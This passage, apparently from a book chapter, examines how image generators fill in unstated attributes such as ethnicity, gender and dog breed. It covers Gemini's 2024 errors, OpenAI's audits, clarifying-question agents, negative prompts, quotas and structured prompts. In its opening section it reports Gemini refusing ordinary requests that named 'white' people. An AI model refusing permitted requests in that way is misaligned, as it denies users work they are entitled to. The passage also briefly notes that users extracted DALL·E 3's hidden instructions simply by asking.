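The second fault made the first harder to correct. Someone who asked simply for Vikings and got Black ones would naturally add "white" to the prompt, and Gemini might then refuse. Together, the two faults could easily look like a deliberate policy against showing white people, though Raghavan denied that this was the intention.

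He didn't say which part of the system Google tuned. Google could have changed the image model's training, the instructions for revising prompts, or both. He also didn't explain why the model became more cautious over time.

The feature returned about six months later. Google's *New in Gemini* announced that the company would start restoring pictures of people over the coming days, using its newer model, Imagen 3. On 29 August, TechCentral.ie's *Google updates AI image generation tools after ‘inaccuracy’ incident* (2024) reported that only paying subscribers would have access. The early version worked only in English and excluded children and photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals. Google said it had made technical improvements and tested the product with better sets of prompts, but it didn't describe a new rule for prompts that don't state ethnicity.

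The technical report *Imagen 3* (2024) includes some measurements of unstated attributes. Google's researchers gave Imagen 2 and Imagen 3 generic prompts for people and used software to classify the apparent age, gender and skin tone of each person. The share of prompts for which every image fell into the same category was lower in Imagen 3, by 6 percentage points for age, 10 for gender and 35 for skin tone.

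This suggests that Imagen 3 varied people more than its predecessor, although a prompt counts as varied even if only one result differs from the rest. The measure can't detect Gemini's most notorious mistake, because a model that drew Vikings of every ethnicity would score well.

### Why a missing word is a poor trigger

Suppose a system chooses an ethnicity at random whenever a prompt mentions a person without specifying one. This works reasonably well for "a doctor", but the system would do the same for "a German soldier in 1943", even though the country, the army and the year largely determine the soldier's ethnicity. The German army had some foreign units, including an Indian legion, but a user who wanted a soldier from one of them would almost certainly say so.

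Google hasn't published its rule, but OpenAI's list of descents allows a rough estimate of how often such a rule would fail. If a system drew evenly from the list's six examples, each soldier would have a one in three chance of being white. All four soldiers in a set of four pictures would be white once in 81 sets, on average.

The difference between this rule and a better one is easy to state mathematically. The simple rule picks an ethnicity from q(ethnicity), a fixed distribution that is the same for every prompt. A better rule would use

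q(ethnicity | whole prompt)

where q is the reference distribution for people who fit the description. It would be broad for "a doctor" and very narrow for the soldier. The system would also have to consider each attribute separately, since the soldier's age and hair colour are still open.

| Prompt | What it settles | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| "A doctor" | Neither gender nor ethnicity | Vary both across images, using a stated reference distribution |
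| "A German soldier in 1943" | Gender and ethnicity, through context | Draw a white man, and vary details such as age and hair colour |
| "A white veterinarian with a dog" | Ethnicity, in words | Draw a white veterinarian, vary the gender, and don't refuse |

Attributes stated in the prompt should take priority over context. A user who asks for a Black German soldier in 1943, for example, may be illustrating an alternative history or casting a play.

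A language model can often make these decisions because it has learned a good deal about history, but only if it is instructed to consider the context. The DALL·E 3 instructions quoted in the forum post barred ChatGPT from altering memes or the origins of fictional characters, but a list like that covers only the cases its writers thought of. The instructions also required ChatGPT to maintain the prompt's original intent, which would prevent changes to the 1943 soldier's ethnicity only if ChatGPT treated his ethnicity as part of that intent.

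Many prompts fall between the doctor and the soldier. A request for a surgeon in London in 1955 makes some groups of people much more likely than others without ruling any out. Historical records might give a sensible distribution, but a user making a classroom poster may prefer a wider mix. Even a system that understands the context perfectly has to make a value judgment.

### The dispute over who sets the default

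Some critics thought Google's motives were worse than its explanation suggested. Eastern Mirror (2024) reported that Musk accused the company of "racist, anti-civilisational programming". We can't tell from the pictures or Raghavan's post what Google's staff intended, but the complaint that Gemini overrode its users doesn't depend on the staff's motives. Someone who asks for a Viking or a 1943 soldier has already given enough information, and Google admitted that it got these cases wrong.

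Popular AI has collected similar complaints about other products. In 2022, an OpenAI user making a storyboard found that a character's ethnicity changed from one picture to the next. Random variation between images doesn't suit a story in which the same person has to reappear. In 2025, an Adobe Firefly user reported getting unwanted mixtures of people in historical illustrations despite giving explicit instructions. These individual complaints don't show how common the problem is.

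An experiment with 1,891 participants, also described by Popular AI, provides a better measurement. Participants wrote prompts to reproduce a target image, and automatic prompt revision cut DALL·E 3's advantage over DALL·E 2 by 58 percent. The result supports the critics where a user has a particular picture in mind. It is weak evidence about users who type "a doctor" and have no preference, and the experiment measured the effect of revision in general rather than of added ethnicities.

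The argument about intent is weaker in another case from the collection. A developer asked DALL·E 3 for a picture of a child named Kate cooking with friends, and the revised prompt gave the children five different ethnic backgrounds. The developer asked whether ethnicity could be left unspecified. The prompt could have left it out, but children in a realistic picture must have some appearance, so the image model would then have chosen how they looked.

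For that reason, others argue that leaving a skewed default in place is also a choice. Balestri calls a model's picture of an unspecified person a "normative statement" about who counts as the default. Stanford HAI's *Demographic Stereotypes* (2023), a policy brief on the audit by Bianchi and colleagues, urges policymakers to address the harm from spreading stereotypes at this scale.

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from OpenAI. In a 2022 post about DALL·E 2's training data, the company reported that filtering out unwanted images had created or amplified demographic biases, and used the prompt "a ceo" as an example. Women were overrepresented among the sexual images its filters removed. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI therefore relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones, which reduced the bias against generating women. Part of the skew had come from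 the company's earlier decisions, so there was no untouched default to return to.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the raw model is neutral. But a company can't use it to choose a distribution for doctors, or to justify the images of 1943 soldiers, whose ethnicity was wrong by any reasonable standard.

A third complaint is about secrecy. A person can want more variety in pictures of doctors and still object to a company changing prompts under rules that users can't read. Google told Gemini's users about the tuning only after it had failed. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that people could get DALL·E 3's instructions by asking for them. People using different accounts received the same text, which suggests it was genuine.

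OpenAI has a partial defence, since its system card disclosed that ChatGPT added details about people. But a user who had read the exact rule, with its phrase "EQUAL probability", could have predicted trouble with historical scenes more easily than one who had read only a general statement about diversity.

*Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) describes a more open approach, in which the user chooses the target, such as an even spread of skin tones or the mix of people in an occupation according to official statistics. A language model then writes prompts for the different groups. In tests, changing the target shifted skin tones in the images in predictable ways. The researchers don't claim to produce the correct ethnic mix, because the statistics use ethnic categories, which don't match neatly with the skin tones they measured.

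Declaring a target wouldn't by itself have prevented the Gemini images, since an even demographic spread is just as inaccurate for Vikings when the user has chosen it. But the user would know why the picture looked that way and could change the setting.

### What OpenAI measured in 2025

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) contains detailed figures on unstated demographics. The company tested DALL·E 3 and the newer GPT-4o image generator with prompts for individuals, such as "a doctor" and "a happy person", and for groups, such as three construction workers. Each prompt ran 20 times. The results for individuals were:

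| Measure | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| White people | 90% | 67% |
| Black people | 0% | 19% |
| East Asian people | 7% | 2% |
| People with light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Prompts that produced more than one gender | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts that produced more than one race | 52% | 85% |

GPT-4o was more varied by most of these measures, but 54 percent of the prompts still produced the same gender in all 20 images. If every prompt had the average 79 percent chance of producing a man, fewer than one in 100 would do that, so some prompts must have much stronger defaults than the average. The groups were much more balanced, at 56 percent men, and every group prompt produced both genders at least once.

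The gender figures for DALL·E 3 differ from those in the 2023 trial, in which most people were female, but the prompts also differed. The trial counted whatever users had requested, probably including many prompts that asked for women, while the 2025 test used prompts that left gender open. DALL·E 3's individuals were 90 percent white even though OpenAI had tuned ChatGPT to vary them. Removing the equal-probability rule may have contributed, but OpenAI doesn't say which instructions it used in the test.

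More variety also didn't clearly bring the images closer to the makeup of the world's population, which was OpenAI's stated aim in 2022. Most people live in Asia, but East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian people together made up only about 4 percent of the individuals in GPT-4o's images, down from 7 percent for DALL·E 3.

By 2025, OpenAI had the more modest goal of getting the model to fill in details according to context and show a relevant range of people instead of only the most common group. It said there was no single correct balance and that it hoped to eventually adapt the results to each user's location. If a user states an attribute, the model should follow it even when the result is historically inaccurate.

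OpenAI also tested for Gemini's first fault. It used prompts that imply demographics without stating them, such as "The founding fathers", and measured how often the people in the images matched the expected demographics. DALL·E 3 scored 92 percent and GPT-4o scored 97 percent.

Companies need to run both kinds of test, because a model that drew only white men would get the founding fathers right and fail on doctors, while a model that varied everyone would do the opposite. The main weakness of OpenAI's historical test is that it uses only prompts with one expected answer, so it doesn't cover the 1955 surgeon. OpenAI also doesn't report how many prompts it used.

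### What later documents report

OpenAI's system cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April 2026, and ChatGPT Images 2.5, published that September, contain no such figures. They concentrate on images that break the company's rules. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, for example, reports how often prompts designed to cause trouble produced sexual, hateful or violent pictures. A test like that can't detect a skewed default, because a picture of a male doctor breaks no rule and comes from an ordinary prompt.

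Google has published even less since *Imagen 3*. Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025) states that specialised teams evaluated "representation" but gives no results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) both advertise "historically accurate scenes", the kind of picture that Gemini got wrong in 2024, but neither includes a test of ethnicity or gender in such scenes. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, Google measured the diversity of styles in non-natural images but reported no equivalent for people.

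Google may have run tests that it didn't publish. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* recommends that developers follow fairness practices suited to their own products, which leaves much of the checking to them.

Outside audits are therefore the main public evidence on more recent models. In Balestri's audit of GPT Image 1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, nearly everyone in the generated images looked white. The prompts were plainer than OpenAI's, so the result isn't directly comparable with GPT-4o's 67 percent. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the variety OpenAI measured in 2025 may not have carried over to its later models.

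## Image agents that ask before they draw

When a prompt doesn't specify what kind of person, dog or breakfast the user has in mind, a system can ask before it draws. Hahn and colleagues at Google DeepMind published three prototypes of such a system in December 2024 and revised the paper in 2025. Each prototype is an *agent*, here a language model (Gemini 1.5) that questions the user, adds the answers to the prompt and sends the result to an image model (Imagen 3). Mehrabi and colleagues had already used questions to clarify prompts with two possible meanings, but the DeepMind agents ask about details that a clear prompt leaves open.

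One of the example prompts is "Image of a rabbit near a cat". An image model will probably draw both animals, but the user may care about the rabbit's breed, the cat's colour, whether the two face each other, or whether they are in a park or at home. Another prompt is for a homemade breakfast on a wooden table, and the breakfast could be American, Indian or Faroese.

### The belief graph

The agent stores its guesses about the picture in a *belief graph*. The graph's *entities* are things that may appear, which in the breakfast example include the breakfast and the table, likely extras such as a fork, and background matters such as the time of day. Each entity has *attributes*, such as cuisine, with a list of possible values and a probability for each. *Relations* connect two entities, for example a fork beside a plate. The graph gives a fork a 35 percent chance of appearing and American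 cuisine a 9 percent chance.

Each entity, attribute and relation also has an importance score between 0 and 1. The cuisine scores higher than the type of wood in the table because it changes the picture more. The language model supplies all these numbers.

The process works as follows:

1. The language model lists the entities in the prompt, including likely ones that the prompt doesn't mention.
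2. It adds attributes and relations, with their probabilities and importance scores, to complete the graph.
3. The agent asks a question or shows the graph to the user.
4. The user answers, or edits the graph directly. In the proposed interface, a user can remove the fork, pick another cuisine from a menu, or move a mug from on the table to under it.
5. The language model merges the new information into the prompt and builds a new graph from it.
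6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat up to a set number of turns, and the image model draws from the updated prompt.

The probabilities are the language model's estimates of what the user wants. Hahn and colleagues state that these estimates don't match the image model's own distribution. For example, the graph might give four dog breeds 25 percent each while the image model draws a retriever four times in five. The interface shows the percentages next to the options, so a user could easily mistake "poodle, 25%" for the chance of getting a poodle.

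### Choosing a question

A good question concerns something that is both uncertain and important. The first prototype calculates a score for every open attribute and asks about the highest:

score = importance of the entity × importance of the attribute × probability that the entity appears × entropy of the values

Relations have a similar score. Entropy is the same measure of uncertainty that GRADE used for cookies. Four equally likely values have an entropy of 2 bits.

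Suppose the prompt is "a dog beside a wooden table". It doesn't specify the dog's breed or the type of wood, and each has four equally likely values. Both objects are certain to appear. For brevity, this example combines the two importance scores into one.

| Open attribute | Importance | Entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breed of the dog | 0.9 | 2 bits | 1.8 |
| Wood of the table | 0.2 | 2 bits | 0.4 |

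The agent asks about the breed. Once the user answers "poodle", that entropy falls to zero and the wood becomes the next candidate.

A weakness of the rule is that the agent is least likely to ask about its strongest default assumptions. If the language model had put 97 percent on golden retriever and 1 percent on each of the other breeds, the entropy would be 0.24 bits and the score 0.22, so the agent would ask about the wood instead. Similarly, an agent whose language model puts nearly all the probability on a doctor being a man will rarely ask about the doctor's gender.

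Importance also depends on what the picture is for. Hahn and colleagues assume for simplicity that one importance score fits everyone. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives the counterexample of a breakfast scene meant to advertise furniture, where the table probably matters more than the food.

In the other two prototypes, the language model chooses which question to ask. The second prototype gives it the belief graph and the conversation so far. The third gives it only the conversation and some written principles, such as avoiding repetition and keeping questions easy to answer.

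### Results with simulated and real people

Hahn and colleagues tested the agents mainly on simulated users. Each simulated user was a language model that answered the agent's questions from a detailed description of a target image. The agent started with a short prompt and had 15 turns. The targets came from COCO, from ImageInWords (a set of images with very long captions) and from DesignBench, a new set of 30 cartoons, photographs and improbable scenes. The table shows how well the final pictures matched the detailed descriptions, measured with VQAScore.

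| Method | COCO | ImageInWords | DesignBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt, no questions | 0.298 | 0.371 | 0.353 |
| Importance and entropy score | 0.583 | 0.506 | 0.685 |
| Language model with the graph | 0.663 | 0.570 | 0.855 |
| Language model with principles only | 0.775 | 0.662 | 0.955 |

The paper says the agents at least doubled the score within five turns. In these figures, which cover all 15 turns, the best agent multiplied it by 2.6 on COCO and 2.7 on DesignBench, but by only 1.8 on ImageInWords, where the score levelled off or fell after about ten turns.

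Large gains were almost guaranteed, because the simulated user's answers came from the same description the test used for scoring, and the baseline never received those details. A longer initial prompt might have done as well, but the experiment didn't test one.

The agent that never used the belief graph to choose its questions scored best. Hahn and colleagues found that the second agent relied too heavily on the importance scores, which were sometimes wrong. The first agent sometimes wasted turns and once asked whether the picture should include a cake that was already in the prompt. The graph may still help show users what the agent has assumed, but these results give little reason to use it for choosing questions.

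Three human raters also ranked the four methods' pictures against the target, for roughly 550 image and dialogue pairs per agent. The paper reports that an agent's picture came first in more than 80 percent of cases, compared with 75 percent expected by chance, since three of the four pictures came from agents. Asking questions gave a modest advantage for content, where the picture made without questions came first 13 to 22 percent of the time, depending on the image set, against 25 percent by chance. On COCO and ImageInWords, the raters put the graph-based language model first for content more often than the principles-only one, the reverse of the automatic scores.

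In a separate survey of 143 regular users of image generators, 55 percent were frequently or very frequently frustrated by having to revise prompts many times. The paper counts 91 percent as expecting clarifying questions to help, but a third of those chose only "could help". The respondents had seen pictures of the feature but hadn't used it.

Wen, Hegemann and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, add the missing comparison with people who rewrite their own prompts. They gave 128 people a design task, such as a logo or a bedroom, and let them decide what they wanted. Half wrote and revised prompts by hand. The other half answered questions from a system that showed a sample picture for each option. The system chose its questions by importance times entropy, as Hahn's first agent does.

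People who answered questions rated the images' match with their intentions 19.8 percent higher and needed 4.88 rounds of image generation on average, compared with 8.06 for those who did not. Their reported workload was not significantly different. But they answered about ten questions each, and the system drew several sample pictures for each question, so the reduction in computation is smaller than the reduction in rounds.

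Wen and colleagues also used simulated users to compare their formula for choosing questions with a language model that chose questions without it. On professional design tasks, similarity to the target was 0.621 with the formula and 0.611 without it, a difference well within the margin of error. Together with the Google DeepMind results, this suggests that asking questions helps much more than the exact rule for choosing them.

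### When a question is worth asking

Importance times entropy ranks the possible questions, but it doesn't show whether even the best one is worth the user's time. Pranav M R and colleagues start from a measure that does:

value of a question = expected quality of the best picture after the answer − expected quality of the best picture now

Suppose a user would rate a picture with the right breed at 1 and one with the wrong breed at 0.4. If the agent guesses among four equally likely breeds, the average rating is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.55, so asking would raise it by 0.45. If the wrong wood lowers the rating only to 0.96, guessing among four equally likely woods averages 0.97, and asking would add 0.03. If reading and answering a question bothers the user as much as a 0.1 drop in the rating, the agent should ask about the breed and choose the wood itself.

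An agent can't calculate this value exactly because it doesn't know the user's ratings. The researchers instead trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, by trial and error. They hid between one and 15 details from long image descriptions and rewarded the model for the share it recovered by questioning a simulated user. With one question per hidden detail, the trained model recovered 78.2 percent, up from 27.7 percent before training. Both versions recovered about 14 percent without questions, so the improvement came from asking better questions.

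They then had 76 people try to recreate target photographs with the help of one version or the other:

| Average per picture | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in similarity to the target | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The trained model's questions were about 21 words longer, so people read and wrote more at each turn. The gains in similarity are small in absolute terms, perhaps because people's first prompts were already detailed, with a median length of 74 words. In the simulations, the trained models tended to stop too early if they could choose when to stop, which lowered the share of details they recovered by 7 to 13 percentage points.

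Language models without such training may rarely ask for clarification. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, more than half of them ambiguous. Most models recognised 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous questions when told to look for ambiguity, but when they were only told to answer, even the model that asked most often sought clarification only about 5 percent of the time. The newest models tested were from the generation of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, and the questions were not about images, so current image assistants may behave differently.

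Answering an assistant's questions can also make people less careful afterwards. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use a text assistant for choices such as buying a smart lock. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Two of every three recommendations broke one of the person's stated requirements.

| | No questions | After two questions |
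|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who answered questions were more satisfied, and they missed faults most often in the parts of the recommendation that a question had covered. Someone who has just chosen a dog's breed might similarly overlook a wrong collar, although faults may be easier to spot in a picture than in a paragraph.

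### Users who don't yet know what they want

Much of this evidence assumes that the user has a finished picture in mind. The simulated users had one by design, and the 76 participants could look at their target throughout. Pranav M R and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences may be uncertain or still changing. Someone who only wanted a cheerful picture for a card would find a question such as "What breed?" hard to answer.

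The participants in the study by Wen and colleagues were closer to ordinary users because they chose their own ideas. Some discovered preferences while answering the questions. One hadn't thought about lighting until the options appeared, and then "definitely had a preference". But participants rated only 53 percent of the questions as useful, and a few wanted to skip questions or go back.

The options may also steer people. Participants chose "Other" in fewer than 5 percent of answers. Wen and colleagues suggest that the lists covered most preferences, but also that typing took more effort than clicking. If a list of breakfasts offers only American, Indian, European and Chinese, a user with no firm idea is unlikely to choose a Faroese one. The language model's defaults can therefore still influence the image through the options it offers, even though the user makes the final selection.

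### Showing several pictures instead

An agent can avoid questions by drawing several different pictures and letting the user pick. This suits people who recognise what they like more easily than they can describe it. It also shows users which attributes their prompt left open. For example, if a prompt for "a doctor" returns pictures of both men and women, the user can see that the prompt didn't specify gender.

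Changing only the seed may still produce four retrievers, so the agent should name a different breed in each prompt, for example by sampling breeds from its belief graph.

Offering pictures to choose from works less well when many attributes matter. Five attributes with four values each allow 1,024 combinations. Five questions can settle all five attributes, while a set of four pictures shows only four combinations. If the pictures differ in several ways at once, the agent also can't tell whether the user chose one for the breed or the lighting. Wen and colleagues reduce this problem by using the same seed for every option and changing only the attribute in question. Because the image model draws the options, users also see how it renders each word.

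People make a similar trade-off in conversation. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) uses the example of a customer who asks a bartender what drinks there are. When people don't know what the customer wants, they tend to list all the drinks if there are few and ask a question if there are many. By that logic, an image agent should show the options when one or two attributes matter and ask when many do.

A third approach is to draw first and ask afterwards. The agent in *ProactGen* (2026), a system for video, makes a draft, then uses eight frames from it to write one to five questions about what is missing or unclear. This avoids the main weakness of the belief graph, because the questions are based on what the generator produced. The drawback is having to generate an extra draft, which is more serious for video than for a picture that takes seconds.

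### What ChatGPT does before drawing

Some research systems include questions to the user in their first step. In *T2I-Copilot* (2025), for example, a language model lists the ambiguous elements of a prompt, with reasons and clarifying questions, before another component chooses an image model.

ChatGPT usually draws straight away. According to OpenAI's *Images in ChatGPT*, a help page from September 2026, the user enters a prompt and the system generates the image. The main exception is templates for common formats such as posters and logos, which may ask follow-up questions with a list of options and space for a typed answer. TechRadar's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 is out* describes a product photo template that asks for a photo of the product, then a style such as "Clean Studio" or "Dramatic", and then a setting.

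Questions make sense here, because someone who wants a product photo or a poster probably has definite requirements. Asking them here doesn't help a person who types "a doctor". The reasoning step that OpenAI added in April 2026 doesn't necessarily help either. TechRadar's *'Not just generating images. It’s thinking'* describes how the model breaks a request into parts and plans how they fit together, but it can choose the doctor's gender while planning, without asking the user.

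Faster generation strengthens the case for drawing first. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reports that the new version cut waiting times by up to half and added comments that users can place directly on the part of a picture they want to change. When a draft is quick to make and easy to correct, a question is worth asking only if it prevents a fairly serious mistake. This favours drawing first when the possible mistake is an unwanted dog breed, which the user will see at once, but not when it is a default that the user is unlikely to notice.

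## How users and developers specify attributes

Users who know what they want can specify it without waiting for an agent to ask, and developers can build software that specifies it for them. Suppose an illustrator needs twelve pictures of dogs for a children's book and wants a mix of breeds, including a dalmatian. If dalmatians make up 2 percent of a model's images for "a dog in a park", twelve pictures have a 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22 percent, chance of including at least one. A 95 percent chance would take 149 pictures, so it is much more efficient to type "a dalmatian in a park".

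### What each of the user's tools fixes

| Tool | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stating breed, colour and setting | Those attributes, if the model follows the prompt | Pose, age, collar and anything else the prompt omits |
| Fixing the seed | The starting noise | What the picture shows once the prompt changes |
| Negative prompt | Makes one thing less likely | What appears instead |
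| Reference image | The look of a particular dog, or a style | Pose and setting, unless the prompt states them |
| Editing a finished image | Most of the existing picture | Small unwanted changes elsewhere |

The *Prompting Guide* from Black Forest Labs, the company behind FLUX, says FLUX.2 gives more weight to what comes first in a prompt, so the illustrator should name the animal's breed before describing the scenery. It recommends 30 to 80 words for most projects. The illustrator can also specify an exact collar colour with a six-digit hex code, but should attach the code to the collar and not to the picture in general.

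Some defaults persist even when the prompt clearly asks for something else. Tucker (2026), in *Inclusive AI Images for Learning*, asked Google's Nano Banana for a left-handed woman writing with her left hand and got a woman writing with her right. Tucker hasn't found any image model that can override this default. Models also do significantly worse on very long prompts than on short ones, according to *DetailMaster* (2025), which tested 12 models on prompts averaging 285 tokens.

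Keeping the *seed* while changing "dalmatian" to "beagle" often preserves some of the layout, which helps when comparing breeds but could make twelve pages look alike. New seeds give more variety in pose. FLUX.2 has a seed setting, but OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* doesn't list one.

A *negative prompt* is a separate text that lists unwanted things. In models that use guidance, the software usually puts it where the empty prompt would go:

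e = e(negative) + w [e(prompt) − e(negative)]

Each step then pushes the image towards the prompt and away from the negative text. In the idealised reading, the result is proportional to

p(image | prompt)^w ÷ p(image | negative)^(w − 1)

Suppose the prompt "a dog" gives 60 percent golden retrievers, 30 percent Labradors and 10 percent poodles, while "golden retriever" gives 96, 3 and 1 percent. With "a dog" as the prompt, "golden retriever" as the negative prompt and w = 2, the shares become about 9, 69 and 23 percent. Golden retrievers fall from 60 to 9 percent, but Labradors become the default, so an illustrator who wants poodles should name them in the prompt.

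FLUX.2 doesn't support negative prompts. Black Forest Labs recommends describing the desired result instead, such as "sharp focus throughout" for "no blur". This is sensible because models handle negation badly in ordinary prompts. But OpenAI recommends stating exclusions in the prompt, for example to keep out logos and watermarks.

*Reference images* are useful when the same dalmatian has to appear on two pages, because even a detailed description fits many dalmatians. FLUX.2 pro accepts up to eight reference images, and FLUX.2 flex accepts up to ten. OpenAI's guide recommends giving each one a number and a role, such as subject, style or background. Otherwise the model might copy the lighting or the lawn along with the dog. A reference image doesn't guarantee a match, and OpenAI warns that GPT Image 2.5 sometimes fails to keep recurring characters consistent.

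*Editing* suits a picture that is nearly right. The illustrator can write "change only the collar to blue" and list what must stay the same. With some models, the illustrator can also mark the area to change with a mask or, in GPT-Image-2.6, a circle drawn on a transparent overlay. OpenAI still recommends comparing the rest of the picture with the original. If part of the picture must stay the same pixel for pixel, OpenAI advises pasting the approved edit into the original image.

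### Why detail narrows one prompt but can widen a set

Running one long, careful prompt twelve times would probably give twelve rather similar pictures. Zhang, Courville and colleagues (2026) measured how prompt length affects the images in *The Intricate Dance of Prompt Complexity, Quality, Diversity, and Consistency*, first released in October 2025. For prompts, they used descriptions of web photographs written by a language model, Gemma 3, in roughly one, two, five or eight words, from "Building" to "Golden domes and buildings against a clear sky". They used 5,000 prompts of each length and generated 20 images per prompt.

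They also tested *prompt expansion*, in which Gemma 3 turned each prompt into 20 different prompts of about 30 words, one for each image. The results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large were:

| Words in original prompt | Diversity | Quality | Consistency | Diversity, expanded | Quality, expanded | Consistency, expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 5.01 | 0.92 | 14.7 | 5.24 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 5.16 | 0.84 | 12.1 | 5.23 | 0.75 |
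| 5 | 4.3 | 5.02 | 0.80 | 9.1 | 5.11 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 4.98 | 0.76 | 7.7 | 5.07 | 0.71 |

The Vendi score measures diversity and could be at most 20 here. The quality score is an automatic estimate of how attractive the images are. The consistency score comes from a vision-language model that answers simple questions about the prompt, such as "Is the dog white?"

Lengthening the prompt from one word to eight cut diversity by 29 percent and hardly changed quality. Consistency also fell, which isn't surprising, since a one-word prompt only requires the model to draw the subject. People shown two sets of 16 images judged the set from a one-word prompt more diverse than the set from an eight-word prompt 79 percent of the time.

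As captions grew much longer, diversity levelled off at around 30 words for most of the models, while consistency kept falling. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may not be able to follow all the added details. Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2025) found in *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling* that diversity can keep falling well beyond that length. They tested four open models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image, with prompts of 250 to 450 words. Images were most varied when the models received only a prompt's first sentence, less varied with the first three sentences, and least varied with the full prompt. Even details the prompts didn't mention, such as hairstyle and background, became more alike. A long description of a poodle might therefore also make the parks behind it less varied.

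Expansion had the opposite effect on diversity, even though it also used long prompts, because each image got a different one. The entropy of a whole set has two parts:

entropy of the set = average entropy within each prompt + information the image gives about which prompt produced it

Adding detail to a prompt usually reduces the variety among its own images, while using different prompts adds variety between prompts. Ruan and colleagues show that with n equally likely prompts, whose images are equally varied and never overlap, the variety between prompts is log n. For six dog breeds, that is log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. Running six equally detailed breed prompts twice each adds the full 2.6 bits, whereas running one detailed poodle prompt twelve times adds none.

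Zhang and colleagues also offer a reason why short prompts cause trouble. "A dog" could mean a poodle, a beagle or any other breed, so the model has to account for how common each breed is. A diffusion model learns which way to move a noisy image, but it doesn't learn these proportions separately. In a small experiment, the researchers trained a model on four clusters of points labelled "white dog", "black dog", "white cat" and "black cat". When they prompted it with "cat" and used strong guidance, the generated points landed between the two cat clusters, where there was almost no training data. A model trained only on the general labels did much better when prompted with "black dog".

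In prompt expansion, the language model supplies the missing proportions, and it may choose them poorly. Zhang and colleagues warn that expansion can add a stereotype to a prompt such as "a doctor" before the image model runs. It can also frustrate a user who wants something generic, such as a simple icon of a bird. In the table, expansion lowered consistency with the original prompt at every length.

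### Templates and quotas

A developer can get much of the benefit of expansion without letting a language model choose the breeds. A *template* is a prompt with named gaps, such as breed, coat, action and setting. If the breed is a required field, the software won't send the prompt until a user or code fills in the breed. Tucker's template for pictures of people has lines for style, subject, body type, clothes, action, setting and lighting. Changing only the body type produced four pictures of a woman outside a café, from very thin to heavyset.

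For the illustrator's book, the code could pick one of six breeds at random for each of the twelve pictures. This removes the image model's default, but any particular breed has an 11 percent chance, or (5/6)¹², of never being picked. A *quota* avoids this by assigning each breed to exactly two pictures.

| Method | A given breed is missing | At least one of the six is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice from six equal options | 11% | 56% |
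| Quota of two each | 0% | 0% |
| Quota of two each, if the model draws the right breed 90% of the time | 1% | 6% |

The zeros apply only if the model always follows the prompt. The last row is calculated as if each picture were an independent attempt, and it leaves out lucky mistakes, such as a failed beagle that comes out as a poodle. In that row, a quota still does much better than random choice, but the chance that all twelve pictures show the requested breed is only 28 percent, so someone still has to check the pictures and redo the failures.

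Quotas can also create new patterns. If the code goes through the breeds and the settings in the same order, every poodle could end up in a kitchen and every beagle on a beach. Shuffling the settings helps, but with only two pictures per breed, it is safer to give each breed two different settings.

A quota works best when the developer knows how many images the set will contain. In an app where each user asks for a single dog, there is no set to balance, and random choice works well across thousands of requests. The same methods apply to the gender of doctors, but someone then has to choose and defend a reference distribution, whereas equal shares for dogs are a matter of taste.

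### Structured prompts

A *structured prompt* goes a step further than a template by keeping each attribute in its own labelled field when it reaches the model. The usual format is JSON, a way of writing data as pairs of names and values. Using the fields that Black Forest Labs suggests for FLUX.2, one page of the book might look like this:

```json
{
  "scene": "a city park after rain",
  "subjects": [
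    {
      "description": "a young dalmatian with a red collar",
      "position": "left foreground",
      "action": "jumping over a puddle"
    }
  ],
  "style": "watercolour for a children's picture book",
  "lighting": "soft morning light"
}
```

The format makes omissions easy to see. This prompt omits the suggested fields for mood, background, composition and camera, so the model chooses them. The format also lets code replace "dalmatian" with "beagle" without changing the descriptions of the puddle or the light.

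JSON syntax itself may not improve the image. Black Forest Labs says FLUX.2 understands JSON and ordinary language equally well, and recommends JSON mainly for automated work and complex scenes. OpenAI treats JSON-like prompts as one format among several and recommends whichever is easiest to read and update.

Bria's FIBO model depends on the format much more. Bria trained it only on structured captions, some more than 1,000 words long. When a user types a short prompt, such as "a houseplant and a white pot", a conversion step first writes a JSON description that specifies every visual factor, according to Bria's *Fibo*. The user can then ask for a change, and the software updates only the relevant fields. Segmind, which hosts the model, says in *How to Use Bria FIBO 2.0* that the current version returns the structured prompt and the seed with every image.

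This doesn't get rid of defaults. If the illustrator types "a dog", the conversion step has to write down some breed, and it could write "golden retriever" every time. But the illustrator can read the breed in the text and correct it before running the model again. With a blank field in FLUX.2, the illustrator sees the choice only in the picture.

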